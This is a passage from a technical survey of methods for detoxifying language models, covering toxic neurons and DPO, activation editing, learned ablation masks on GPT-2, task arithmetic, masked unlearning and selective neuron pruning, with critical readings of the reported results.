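They did this for GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training a separate probe for each. All four probes classified more than 91% of held-out comments correctly. They counted toxic neurons in two ways. The broad set is the 256 value vectors closest to the probe, twice Lee and colleagues' number to allow for larger models. The narrow set contains only neurons with at least one word that GPT-4o judged toxic among their top ten tokens.

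The share of DPO's effect that patching reproduces is the drop in toxicity from patching divided by the drop from DPO. In GPT-2, patching the broad set lowered the Detoxify score from 0.545 to 0.465 and DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the share is 0.080 / 0.335, or 23.9%.

| Model | Neurons in the narrow set | Share of DPO's effect, narrow set | Share of DPO's effect, top 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
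| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation works best on GPT-2 Medium, the only model they studied. Some of the gap between models may come from using 256 neurons in each, which is 0.26% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons but only 0.06% of Llama's or Mistral's. Size cannot account for the whole gap, because Llama and Mistral have the same number of neurons, yet the 256 neurons explain much more in one than in the other.

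In Llama, only 7 of the 256 neurons closest to the probe promote a recognisably toxic word. Even the probe's own top tokens in that model include "kommen" and "iyah" alongside swearwords. In the larger models, then, choosing the neurons closest to the probe would give a mostly different set from choosing those that promote toxic words.

Patching with averages probably overstates how much these neurons explain. A neuron that fires strongly on a few tokens and stays quiet on the rest has a low average, so holding it at that average removes the peaks completely, whereas DPO would only have lowered them. The small shares are therefore hard to attribute to the patching method.

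These results leave open whether removing toxic neurons is a useful way to detoxify a model. Yang and colleagues tested an explanation of DPO, which changes each neuron only slightly. Removing the neurons completely could reduce toxicity more than setting them to their post-DPO levels.

### Why earlier versions gave different shares

Versions of the study differ on how much of the toxicity reduction comes from dampened toxic neurons. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) put the share at 31.8%. A month later, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) put it at 4.9%. The 2025 paper gives a range of 2.5% to 24%.

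The 2024 shares and the 2025 shares measure different things. Both 2024 figures come from projecting activation changes onto the probe. In the 2025 paper's notation, the change for neuron $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\mathrm{pre}}\mathbf{v}_i^{\mathrm{pre}} - m_i^{\mathrm{dpo}}\mathbf{v}_i^{\mathrm{dpo}}\right) \cdot \frac{\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert},$$

with activations averaged over the prompts and 20 generated tokens. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron adds less of the toxicity direction after DPO than before. Adding up $\Delta_i$ over a set of neurons gives that set's share of the movement along the probe. The calculation takes no account of how later layers respond to the change, and it never scores any text. The 2025 shares come from running the patched model and scoring what it writes.

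The two projections, made by the same group a month apart, still differ, at 31.8% and 4.9%. The most likely reason is that the lower figure uses a narrower definition of a toxic neuron. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which also gives 4.9%, treats neurons that "do not promote toxic tokens" as a separate source of the reduction, contributing through weak alignment with the probe. If the 31.8% figure counted every dampened neuron that leans towards toxicity at all, it would include thousands of these, which would make the share larger.

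Any statement that toxic neurons explain a certain percentage of DPO's effect needs to specify the definition of a toxic neuron, the model and the measure. It would be wrong to read the sequence as repeated corrections of one estimate. The share is well below half in every version.

### Four ways for a neuron to become less toxic

To find where the rest of the reduction comes from, Yang and colleagues took all neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ and sorted them into four groups by two signs, the sign of the value vector's alignment with the probe and the sign of the neuron's activation. A neuron's effect along the toxicity direction depends on both. The last four columns give each group's share of those neurons.

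| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

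Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the first row. The last row, the least intuitive, describes neurons whose value vectors point away from toxicity but whose activations are negative. Such a neuron subtracts its vector from the residual stream, which pushes the stream towards toxicity. If DPO moves its activation from −0.10 to −0.09, that push shrinks by a tenth. In GPT-2 Medium, this group makes up half of the neurons that became less toxic, and a ranking by similarity to the probe would place the whole group near the bottom.

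Some of these vectors have a clear meaning when multiplied by −1 and projected onto the vocabulary. One from GPT-2 then promotes "darn, kidding, freaking" along with stronger words, and another promotes "harmful, worse, unfavorable, disturbing".

Small negative activations matter because there are so many of them. Under the older ReLU activation function, they would all be zero. In GPT-2 Medium, nine out of ten neurons that became less toxic have a negative average activation. Each adds almost nothing to the residual stream, but about 52,000 of them together can shift it noticeably.

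The four groups are less informative than they may seem. Two signs with two values each make four combinations, so every neuron with a positive $\Delta_i$ must fall into one of them. Within each group, the activation must have moved in the helpful direction, since the value vectors hardly change. DPO also doesn't seem to treat neurons according to their toxicity. Yang and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.004 or less in every model) between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its value vector matches the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random. Between 52% and 58% of neurons ended up adding less of the toxicity direction and the others added more, so most of the changes cancel and DPO's net effect is what remains.

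The groups do become informative when Yang and colleagues patch them. They started with the first group and added the others one at a time, which gave these Detoxify scores:

| Neurons set to their post-DPO activations | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Towards toxicity, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
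| Also away from toxicity, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also towards toxicity, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO itself | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The second line is the most informative because it uses a broad definition of toxic neurons, which includes every neuron that leans towards toxicity, fires positively and was dampened by DPO (around 61,000 in Llama). Patching them all reproduces 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2% to 7% in the other three models, so even with this definition the original explanation does not hold outside GPT-2.

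However, the effects of patching are not additive, so the order in which the groups are added affects how much each seems to contribute. In Mistral, these roughly 71,000 neurons lowered toxicity by 0.005, while the 256 neurons closest to the probe had lowered it by 0.052. The individual steps are therefore less reliable than the final row.

Patching all four groups beats DPO on GPT-2 and Mistral and falls somewhat short of it on Llama and Gemma. It can beat DPO because the patch copies only the changes that moved away from toxicity. As a check, Yang and colleagues instead patched the neurons that had moved towards toxicity. Toxicity scores rose in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2 and 0.611 in Mistral. The GPT-2 result is hard to interpret because log perplexity also rose, from 3.08 to 6.05. In Gemma and Mistral, toxicity rose with little change in perplexity, which is better evidence that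 the direction of the changes matters and not just their size.

Patching harms the model in a way that perplexity doesn't measure. When all four groups were patched in GPT-2, F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.170 but log perplexity stayed at 3.08. The stable perplexity is surprising because the patch holds more than half of the model's neurons at fixed values.

### Editing activations without DPO

Patching needs a model that has already been through DPO, so it is no use as a detoxification method. Yang and colleagues turned the finding into one that needs only a toxicity direction. It has four steps:

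1. Sort all MLP neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative.
2. In each of the four groups, select a fixed fraction of the neurons, starting with those most aligned with the direction (or most opposed to it).
3. For neurons that point towards toxicity, lower the activation by 1% of its size.
4. For neurons that point away from toxicity, raise it by 1% of its size.

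For an activation $m$ with the sign of its group, this amounts to

$$m \to m - 0.01\,|m| \quad \text{(towards toxicity)}, \qquad m \to m + 0.01\,|m| \quad \text{(away from toxicity)}.$$

A 1% change is enough to matter because the changes never cancel. In normal operation, some neurons increase toxicity and others reduce it, so their net contribution is much smaller than the sum of their absolute contributions. The edit shifts every selected neuron away from toxicity, so the total shift along the probe direction is 1% of the sum of the absolute contributions, taken over hundreds of thousands of neurons in the larger models.

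The direction can come from the probe, which is trained on labelled comments. Yang and colleagues also built one from token embeddings alone, which requires no labelled text or training. They subtracted the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from the average embedding of five swearwords.

They recommend editing 55% of the neurons in each group as the best compromise between toxicity and F1. At that setting the results are as follows, with toxicity first and F1 second in each cell:

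| Model | Unmodified | DPO | Editing with the probe | Editing with token embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 / 0.193 | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.203 / 0.183 | 0.282 / 0.180 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.225 | 0.241 / 0.221 | 0.241 / 0.196 | 0.318 / 0.204 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.231 | 0.245 / 0.228 | 0.216 / 0.210 | 0.250 / 0.198 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 0.223 | 0.125 / 0.202 | 0.239 / 0.201 |

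According to the paper's abstract, the method outperforms DPO in reducing toxicity while preserving perplexity. When the edit uses the probe at the recommended setting, this claim holds clearly for Mistral, modestly for Gemma and barely for GPT-2, while the two methods tie on Llama. When the edit uses token embeddings, it reduces toxicity less than DPO on all four models.

Editing more neurons lowers toxicity further. At 60%, the probe version gives lower toxicity than DPO on every model, with 0.183 on Llama. At 80%, its toxicity falls to 0.045 on Llama and 0.038 on Mistral, but F1 drops to 0.186 and 0.179. The embedding version also gives lower toxicity than DPO on every model at 80%, but it raises Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 5.82, which means ordinary perplexity rises from about 7 to over 300.

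The probe edit damaged Llama less than DPO did when measured by perplexity, but more when measured by F1. DPO raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, which roughly doubles its perplexity, even though Yang and colleagues had tuned the training to avoid this. The probe edit at 55% raised it only to 1.96. However, DPO left F1 within 2% of its original value on every model, while the edit lowered it by 5% on GPT-2 and 13% on Llama, which Yang and colleagues call a slight decrease. The two measures may disagree because perplexity tests predictions on text that someone else wrote, whereas F1 tests what the model writes itself, where small errors can build up from one token to the next. If so, F1 is closer to what a user would notice, although word overlap with Wikipedia is a crude measure of quality.

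The comparison also slightly favours the edit, because Yang and colleagues chose the 55% setting using the same toxicity and F1 scores that they report.

Yang and colleagues also tried selecting the neurons with the weakest activations instead of those most aligned with the probe, while still using the probe to decide which way to move each one. At 55%, toxicity was 0.111 on GPT-2, 0.258 on Llama, 0.330 on Gemma and 0.229 on Mistral. These results are much better than the original selection's on GPT-2 and worse on the other three, but toxicity is still far lower than in the unmodified models. The choice of neurons makes some difference, but the edit does not depend on finding a special set of toxic ones. It is more like subtracting a toxicity direction at every layer than removing toxic units. It also avoids much of the damage from subtracting at the last layer alone, which left Llama with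 a toxicity of 0.335 and a log perplexity of 2.72.

The analysis above treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the three main directions extracted from GPT-2's toxic-leaning neurons, they had to abandon the four groups, because 74.3% of neurons had become less toxic along one direction and more toxic along another after DPO.

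## Training a mask on toxic text

Researchers can find toxic units by freezing a model's weights and training only the numbers in an ablation mask. Word lists and probes instead rank neurons by the direction of their value vectors, which may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing them. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a mask over the connections between GPT-2 Small's components. Cutting 12 of the 11,611 connections lowered the toxicity of the model's output by 28% and hardly affected its predictions on ordinary text. Its predictions on toxic text also hardly changed, although the training was designed to make them much worse.

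### GPT-2 Small as a graph

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. With the input and output, that makes 144 + 12 + 2 = 158 nodes.

At first sight there are no separate connections to cut, because every component reads the same residual stream. But the stream is a sum. The MLP in layer 7, for example, reads

$$S_7 = I + \sum_{i<7} M_i + \sum_{i\le 7}\sum_j A_{i,j},$$

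where $I$ is the input embedding, $M_i$ is the output of the MLP in layer $i$ and $A_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer. Each term is a connection from one earlier component to this MLP. A researcher can replace a term here and leave it untouched in the sums that other components read.

The 158 nodes form 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't use each other's output, which rules out 66 pairs per layer, or 792 in all, and leaves 11,611 connections.

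If one attention head uses an MLP's output to produce insults and another uses it for grammar, cutting the connection to the first head can leave the second unaffected, whereas removing a neuron affects both. But each MLP in this graph is a single node containing 3,072 neurons, so a cut blocks the output of all 3,072 from reaching the component at the other end.

A cut connection is also harder to build permanently into a model's weights than a change to a neuron, because a component's connections to later components all share the same output weights. Li and colleagues therefore make the cuts while the model runs.

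### The loss and the growing penalty

Each connection $e$ gets a mask weight $w_e$. If the earlier component's output is $v$ and its replacement value is $\mu$ (zero or the component's average output, depending on the type of ablation), the later component receives

$$w_e v + (1 - w_e)\mu.$$

If the mask weight is 0.25, the output is 4 and the average is 2, the value passed on is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. A weight of 1 would pass on the full output of 4, and a weight of 0 would pass on only the average of 2.

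These partial cuts make the search feasible. There are roughly $10^{40}$ ways to choose 12 connections out of 11,611, so nobody could try them all. The blend changes smoothly with $w_e$, however, so gradient descent can adjust all the mask weights together. They start at 1, which reproduces the original model, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda(t)\,R.$$

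The first term is the model's loss on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. The second is its loss on posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that Perspective had scored above 0.9. Loss is high when the model assigns the text a low probability, so subtracting the second term favours masks that make the model worse at predicting toxic posts. The constant $\alpha$ was 0.2 for one mask and 0.15 for the other.

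The third term is meant to keep the number of cuts small. Its strength, $\lambda(t) = (t-20)/10000$, grows during training. Li and colleagues found that with this schedule, training first produces a set of cuts that suppresses the behaviour and then reduces the number of cuts.

As printed, the formula for GPT-2 would do the opposite. It defines $R$ as $\sum_e w_e$, the sum of the mask weights. An intact connection adds 1 to this sum and a cut one adds 0, so a growing multiple of it would reward cutting more and more connections. The printed sign is almost certainly a mistake, for several reasons:

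- A footnote in the paper states that the term penalises large sets of cuts.
- With the sign reversed, the schedule makes sense. It gives a slight reward for cutting up to $t = 20$, which helps the mask move away from its starting point, and a growing penalty afterwards.
- A second experiment in the paper, on handwritten digits, uses $\sum_e \sqrt{1-w_e}$, which does penalise cuts.
- Training ended with only 12 cuts, an unlikely result if the loss had increasingly rewarded cutting.

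The intended penalty was probably $\sum_e (1-w_e)$ or something equivalent.

After training, Li and colleagues round every mask weight to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the connection in the example is cut completely and passes on 2 instead of 2.5. If its weight were 0.6, it would pass on the full 4. The final model therefore differs somewhat from the trained one, especially if many weights end up between 0 and 1. A linear penalty does not discourage these intermediate weights, since two half-cuts add the same penalty as one full cut. Under the square-root penalty, two half-cuts add 1.41 and one full cut adds 1, which discourages half-cuts.

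### What 12 and 84 cuts achieved

The mask with 12 cuts uses zero ablation and the one with 84 uses mean ablation. Li and colleagues compared both masks with two ways of changing the weights. Joint fine-tuning trains all the weights on the first two terms of the same loss and stops early to avoid overfitting. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

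The table's toxicity columns give Detoxify scores for each model's output after a toxic prompt. The "worst prompts" are those for which the original model's output scored above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
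| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The 84 cuts lowered toxicity by 38%, and the model predicted ordinary text slightly better than before. The two masks also differ in the type of ablation and in $\alpha$, so this doesn't show that more cuts are better.

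Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output, but it also raised the model's loss on ordinary text following a toxic passage from 4.617 to 7.402. At that loss, the model gives the average token about one-sixteenth of the probability that the original model did. It seems to have learned to predict text poorly after toxic input. Since the toxicity test also starts from toxic prompts, some of the near-zero score probably reflects incoherent output. Such a model would be a poor choice for summarising or answering abusive messages.

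The jointly fine-tuned model's loss of 11.817 was measured on toxic text it had not seen in training, so what it learned clearly carried over to new examples. The results therefore don't support Li and colleagues' worry that a fine-tuned model would merely memorise the toxic examples, although a mask, with only 11,611 adjustable numbers, does leave much less room for memorising.

The scores on the worst prompts exaggerate every method's effect. Li and colleagues selected these prompts because the original model had happened to respond to them with very toxic text, so almost any change to the model, or possibly just sampling from it again, would lower the average. The scores over all toxic prompts don't have this problem.

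The 12-cut mask did better than task arithmetic on the toxicity of the output and on ordinary text. Another stated goal was to raise the loss on toxic text, and task arithmetic raised it more, although the paper describes the mask as better on every measure.

### Less toxic output, but almost the same loss on toxic text

Li and colleagues define a behaviour as a type of text on which the model's loss is below a threshold $K$. Removing the behaviour means pushing the loss above $K$ without making unrelated text harder to predict. They tested this on toxic passages on which the original model's loss was below 5. The average loss on these passages rose from 4.435 to 4.486 with 12 cuts and to 4.470 with 84, so if $K$ is 5, neither mask removed the behaviour. Joint fine-tuning did remove it, raising the loss to 13.020. Over all toxic text, the 84-cut model's loss fell, so it predicted toxic posts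 slightly better than the original.

The 12-cut mask does not improve the training loss on held-out text. Without the penalty, the loss is 4.264 − 0.2 × 4.954 = 3.273 for the original model and 3.275 for the masked one. The 84-cut mask, with its smaller $\alpha$, lowers the loss from 3.521 to 3.446, but only because the masked model predicts ordinary text better.

The output may have become less toxic despite the small rise in loss because loss averages over every token in a post, and most words in an abusive post are ordinary. Suppose a cut makes one slur in a 25-token post five times less likely and changes nothing else. The average loss rises by only $\ln(5)/25$, or 0.064, which is close to the 0.073 that 12 cuts produced. A classifier that reacts strongly to the slur could still give the model's output a much lower toxicity score. If so, the method worked, but the definition of removal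 was a poor match for what people want from detoxification.

The particular choice of connections may also have mattered little. Li and colleagues report no control with random cuts. Twelve random cuts could easily miss every important connection, so a fair control would need random cuts that change the model's predictions about as much as the chosen cuts did.

The method did meet its own definition in the handwritten-digit experiment. Li and colleagues merged the ten digits into five pairs, so that a mask couldn't succeed just by disconnecting the output for 3. They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons, then used 30 examples of the digit 3 to learn a mask over its roughly 38,000 weights. Cutting 400 connections reduced accuracy on new images of 3 from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. The network is tiny, and each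 connection in its graph is a single weight, so the result is only weak evidence about language models. It suggests that the weak effect on toxic loss in GPT-2 may come from the coarse graph or the toxic data rather than from mask training itself.

### Fine-tuning on toxic text and subtracting the change

The masks above involve no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on toxic text belongs to task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{toxic}}$ for the weights after training on toxic text, the edited model is

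$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\mathrm{toxic}} - \theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. If toxic training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the method with $\lambda = 1$ lowers it to 0.47. It assumes that if moving in one direction makes a model more toxic, moving the opposite way makes it less so.

Ilharco and colleagues obtained the toxic weights by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 in Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments.

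| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic generations | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Random weight change of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Toxic weight change subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

The random change had little effect on toxicity or perplexity, so the direction of the subtracted change matters and not just its size. The mask experiment lacks this kind of control. Subtraction also led to lower toxicity and perplexity than fine-tuning on harmless comments.

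Task arithmetic looks much weaker in Li and colleagues' experiment, where it cut toxicity by only 23%. But they used a smaller model, 4chan posts instead of Civil Comments, and much harder prompts, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A model trained on toxic comments learns toxicity but also practises writing grammatical English, so subtracting the whole change removes some of that ability too. To separate the two, *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) trains a small add-on module on toxic instructions and subtracts only part of what the module learned. On 200 test instructions, half of them toxic, this reduced toxicity more than subtracting everything. Subtraction can also leave some harmful knowledge in place, as Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* when they fine-tuned on harmful data and subtracted the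 result.

### Adding a mask to the toxic fine-tuning

A mask could make the subtraction more selective. With one mask value $\gamma$ per weight, between 0 and 1, the edit becomes

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,\gamma \odot (\theta_{\mathrm{toxic}} - \theta),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Setting every mask value to 1 gives task arithmetic. A sparse mask would reverse only the changes that matter most for toxicity.

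Such a mask can be learned after fine-tuning. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) look for a small set of weights that carries a newly learned skill. They copy the fine-tuned values of those weights into the original model and learn the mask so that this "grafted" model performs almost as well as the fully fine-tuned one. Applied to a model fine-tuned on toxic text, the same procedure would show which weights carry the toxic behaviour it learned. However, no well-documented method appears to fine-tune a model on toxic text and then learn a mask over the neurons or weights to remove.

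The closest documented method learns its mask during the fine-tuning and aims at facts and copyrighted text. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it ALKN in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. They wanted a model to forget several sets of data one after another, as a company would have to if users kept asking it to delete their data. For each set, ALKN fine-tunes the model on the unwanted text and subtracts the weight change. During fine-tuning, each weight has a running score $m$, and only weights with scores above a threshold may change. The threshold rises as training goes on, so fewer and fewer weights remain adjustable. After each step, the score changes by the rule

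$$m \leftarrow m + \lambda\,G_u G_r - \mu M.$$

Here $G_u$ is the slope of the loss on unwanted text with respect to that weight, $G_r$ is the corresponding slope for ordinary text, and $M$ is 1 if an earlier round of forgetting used the weight and 0 otherwise. The last term favours weights that earlier rounds haven't used, so that damage doesn't accumulate in the same weights.

The product $G_u G_r$ should give higher scores to weights that can change without harming ordinary text, but its printed sign looks wrong. Suppose both slopes are positive, so raising the weight makes both kinds of text harder to predict. Fine-tuning on the unwanted text lowers the weight, and the subtraction then raises it above its original value. This harms ordinary text, yet the printed rule increases the weight's score. The stated goal is to minimise the loss on ordinary text after the subtraction, which would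 require a minus sign.

The mask still seems to help in the experiments. In one, Phi-1.5, a small open model, had to forget five groups of four fictional authors, one group at a time. The utility column combines several measures of what the model can still do, and the overlap column compares its answers about the forgotten authors with the correct ones. Wuerkaixi and colleagues count an overlap of about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting.

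| Method, after five rounds | Utility | Overlap with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.524 | 0.985 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.296 | 0.303 |
| ALKN without the mask | 0.389 | 0.307 |
| ALKN | 0.453 | 0.331 |

The version without the mask forgot slightly more, which may explain a little of its lower utility. If the software follows the printed rule, the benefit may come mainly from changing fewer weights, and different ones in each round. The experiment used invented biographies, and a fact may be easier to forget than a tone that can appear in any sentence.

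Other researchers combine masks and harmful fine-tuning to protect a model from someone else's training. *Antidote* (2024) removes weights after a user has fine-tuned a model on harmful data. It picks the weights with an importance score computed on harmful examples, so its mask isn't trained. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removes weights before the fine-tuning to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad advice in one field, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations too. Removing weights linked to one harmful field substantially reduced this spread, often even when the later training was on a different field. This suggests that different kinds of harmful output share some weights, which would help any method that has examples of only a few kinds of abuse.

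### Learned masks in later unlearning research

Most later work on learned masks is about unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) trained masks over the weights or neurons of several GPT-2 models. They found that removing a very small fraction of these weights or neurons could suppress chosen facts and leave most other abilities intact.

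The most direct recent counterpart of the toxicity mask works on single neurons. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, freeze the model and give selected MLP neurons a gate $\gamma_i$ that changes the activation from $m_i$ to $(1-\gamma_i)\,m_i$. A gate of 0 leaves the neuron alone and a gate of 1 removes it, the reverse of Li and colleagues' convention. The gates minimise

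$$\sum_{\text{unwanted tokens}} \log p(\text{token}) \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_i \gamma_i.$$

The first term makes the unwanted tokens less likely. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions on other text have moved from the original ones. The last term, which now has the correct sign, penalises removing neurons.

Zhang and colleagues' loss targets the unwanted tokens, whereas Li and colleagues' loss treats all words in a toxic post alike. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the unwanted tokens are statements that trusted documents don't support and about which the model is inconsistent. A version for toxicity could target the slurs in a post and ignore the harmless words around them. Zhang and colleagues also narrow the search before training by giving gates only to the neurons whose activations most affect the probability of the unwanted tokens. They estimate this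 effect by multiplying each activation by its gradient.

The goal of one test was to make Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, forget economics. Its accuracy on economics questions fell from 60.2% to 14.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.6% to 57.2%. When the target was law, accuracy on law questions fell from 56.7% to 15.3%, but accuracy on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 71.3% to 48.9%.

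Scores of 14% and 15% are suspiciously low. MMLU questions have four answer choices, so a model that had lost its knowledge of the subject should get about 25% right by chance. A model that scores well below that must either fail to give valid answers or retain enough knowledge to avoid the correct ones, in which case the gates have hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

Tokens can also have learned weights. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly training should suppress each token in the text to be forgotten. A small linear scorer computes these weights from the model's internal activations, and a penalty keeps their total near a chosen fraction of the number of tokens. The scorer learns only from the unlearning objective, so nobody has to mark the important words. This could address the dilution in toxic posts, but the scorer might not give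 high weights to the words that people find offensive.

In many papers on unlearning, including *SIMU* (2025), *CLUE* (2025) and *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025), a mask selects which parts of the model further fine-tuning may change, rather than switching parts off. *CLUE* first trains neurons that matter only for the unwanted text, using only the forgetting loss. It then trains neurons that matter for both unwanted and ordinary text, adding a loss that protects the ordinary text. Fine-tuning can adjust what these shared neurons do, whereas an ablation mask can only keep or remove them.

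### Whether the behaviour can return

An ablation mask doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who controls the software can restore the original model by deleting the mask. Even if the cuts were permanent, further training might restore the toxic behaviour through other parts of the model, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Related work on facts gives some reason for concern that retraining could bring back removed behaviour. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, fine-tuned only selected components of three models to change which sport each model associated with an athlete. They then retrained each model on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts when the components had been chosen by their effect on the model's output, but only about 20% when they were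 the MLP layers that first look up the athlete's sport.

Guo and colleagues think the first kind of edit blocks the step that turns stored knowledge into an answer and leaves the knowledge in place. They also trained masks that set individual weights to zero. Masks that weren't confined to the lookup layers removed a larger share of the weights in the answering step than in the lookup step. A toxicity mask also learns only from the model's output, so it could have the same weakness. The comparison isn't exact, because toxicity may not have a lookup step to target.

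A mask designed with retraining in mind may remain more effective after it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) combines two masks, one that protects general knowledge and one that keeps training from merely activating parts of the model that suppress harmful output. Without the second mask, Qwen2.5-3B still became safe at first, but the improvement collapsed after retraining.

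## Deleting neurons that matter more for toxic text than for other text

Selective pruning, like a trained mask, aims to make a model worse at producing toxic text while keeping it good at everything else, but it needs no training. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) run a model on toxic text and other text, measure how active each neuron is on each kind, and delete those that are relatively more active on toxic text. This requires only forward passes, in which the model reads text as usual, whereas training a mask also requires backward passes to compute gradients. One consumer graphics card was enough for all their experiments. In GPT-2 Large, the method cut the share of toxic continuations of a test prompt from 3.5% to 0.3%.

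### Measuring importance

Pochinkov and Schoots observed that most neurons have activations close to zero most of the time. They treat zero as a neuron's default and measure its importance by how far its activations depart from that default. Let $m_i(d)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on token $d$, in a dataset of $N$ tokens. They tried four measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of tokens on which $m_i(d) > 0$ |
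| Mean absolute activation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_d \lvert m_i(d)\rvert$ |
| Root mean square | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d m_i(d)^2}$ |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_d \left(m_i(d)-\bar m_i\right)^2}$ |

The root mean square gives more weight to rare, strong activations than the mean absolute activation does. A neuron with an activation of 0 on nine tokens and 1 on the tenth has a mean absolute activation of 0.1 but a root mean square of 0.32. The standard deviation is zero for a neuron whose activation never changes. The reasoning for using it is that a constant output carries no information about the text. Mean absolute activation worked most reliably, so most of the results use it.

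A neuron's score is its importance on the text to forget divided by its importance on the text to keep:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{I_i(\text{forget})}{I_i(\text{keep}) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron has a mean absolute activation of 0.6 on toxic comments and 0.1 on civil ones. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its score is 6. A neuron with 0.9 on both has a score of 1, so the method spares it even though it is busier on toxic text than the first.

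The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the activations, so a neuron with activations of 0.006 and 0.001 also scores about 6, although deleting it would change almost nothing. Accounting for the length of the value vector wouldn't help, because the length would cancel out. The ratio also doesn't reflect the direction of a neuron's effect, so a neuron that makes insults less likely can score as high as one that makes them more likely.

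### Deleting a neuron from the weights

Pochinkov and Schoots delete an MLP neuron by setting its key vector, input bias and value vector to zero, which amounts to a permanent zero ablation.

They also delete "attention neurons", their term for single coordinates of an attention head's output, taken after the head has combined information from earlier tokens and before it writes to the residual stream. To delete one, they zero the weights that compute the coordinate and the weights that write it to the stream. GPT-2 Large has about 46,000 attention neurons.

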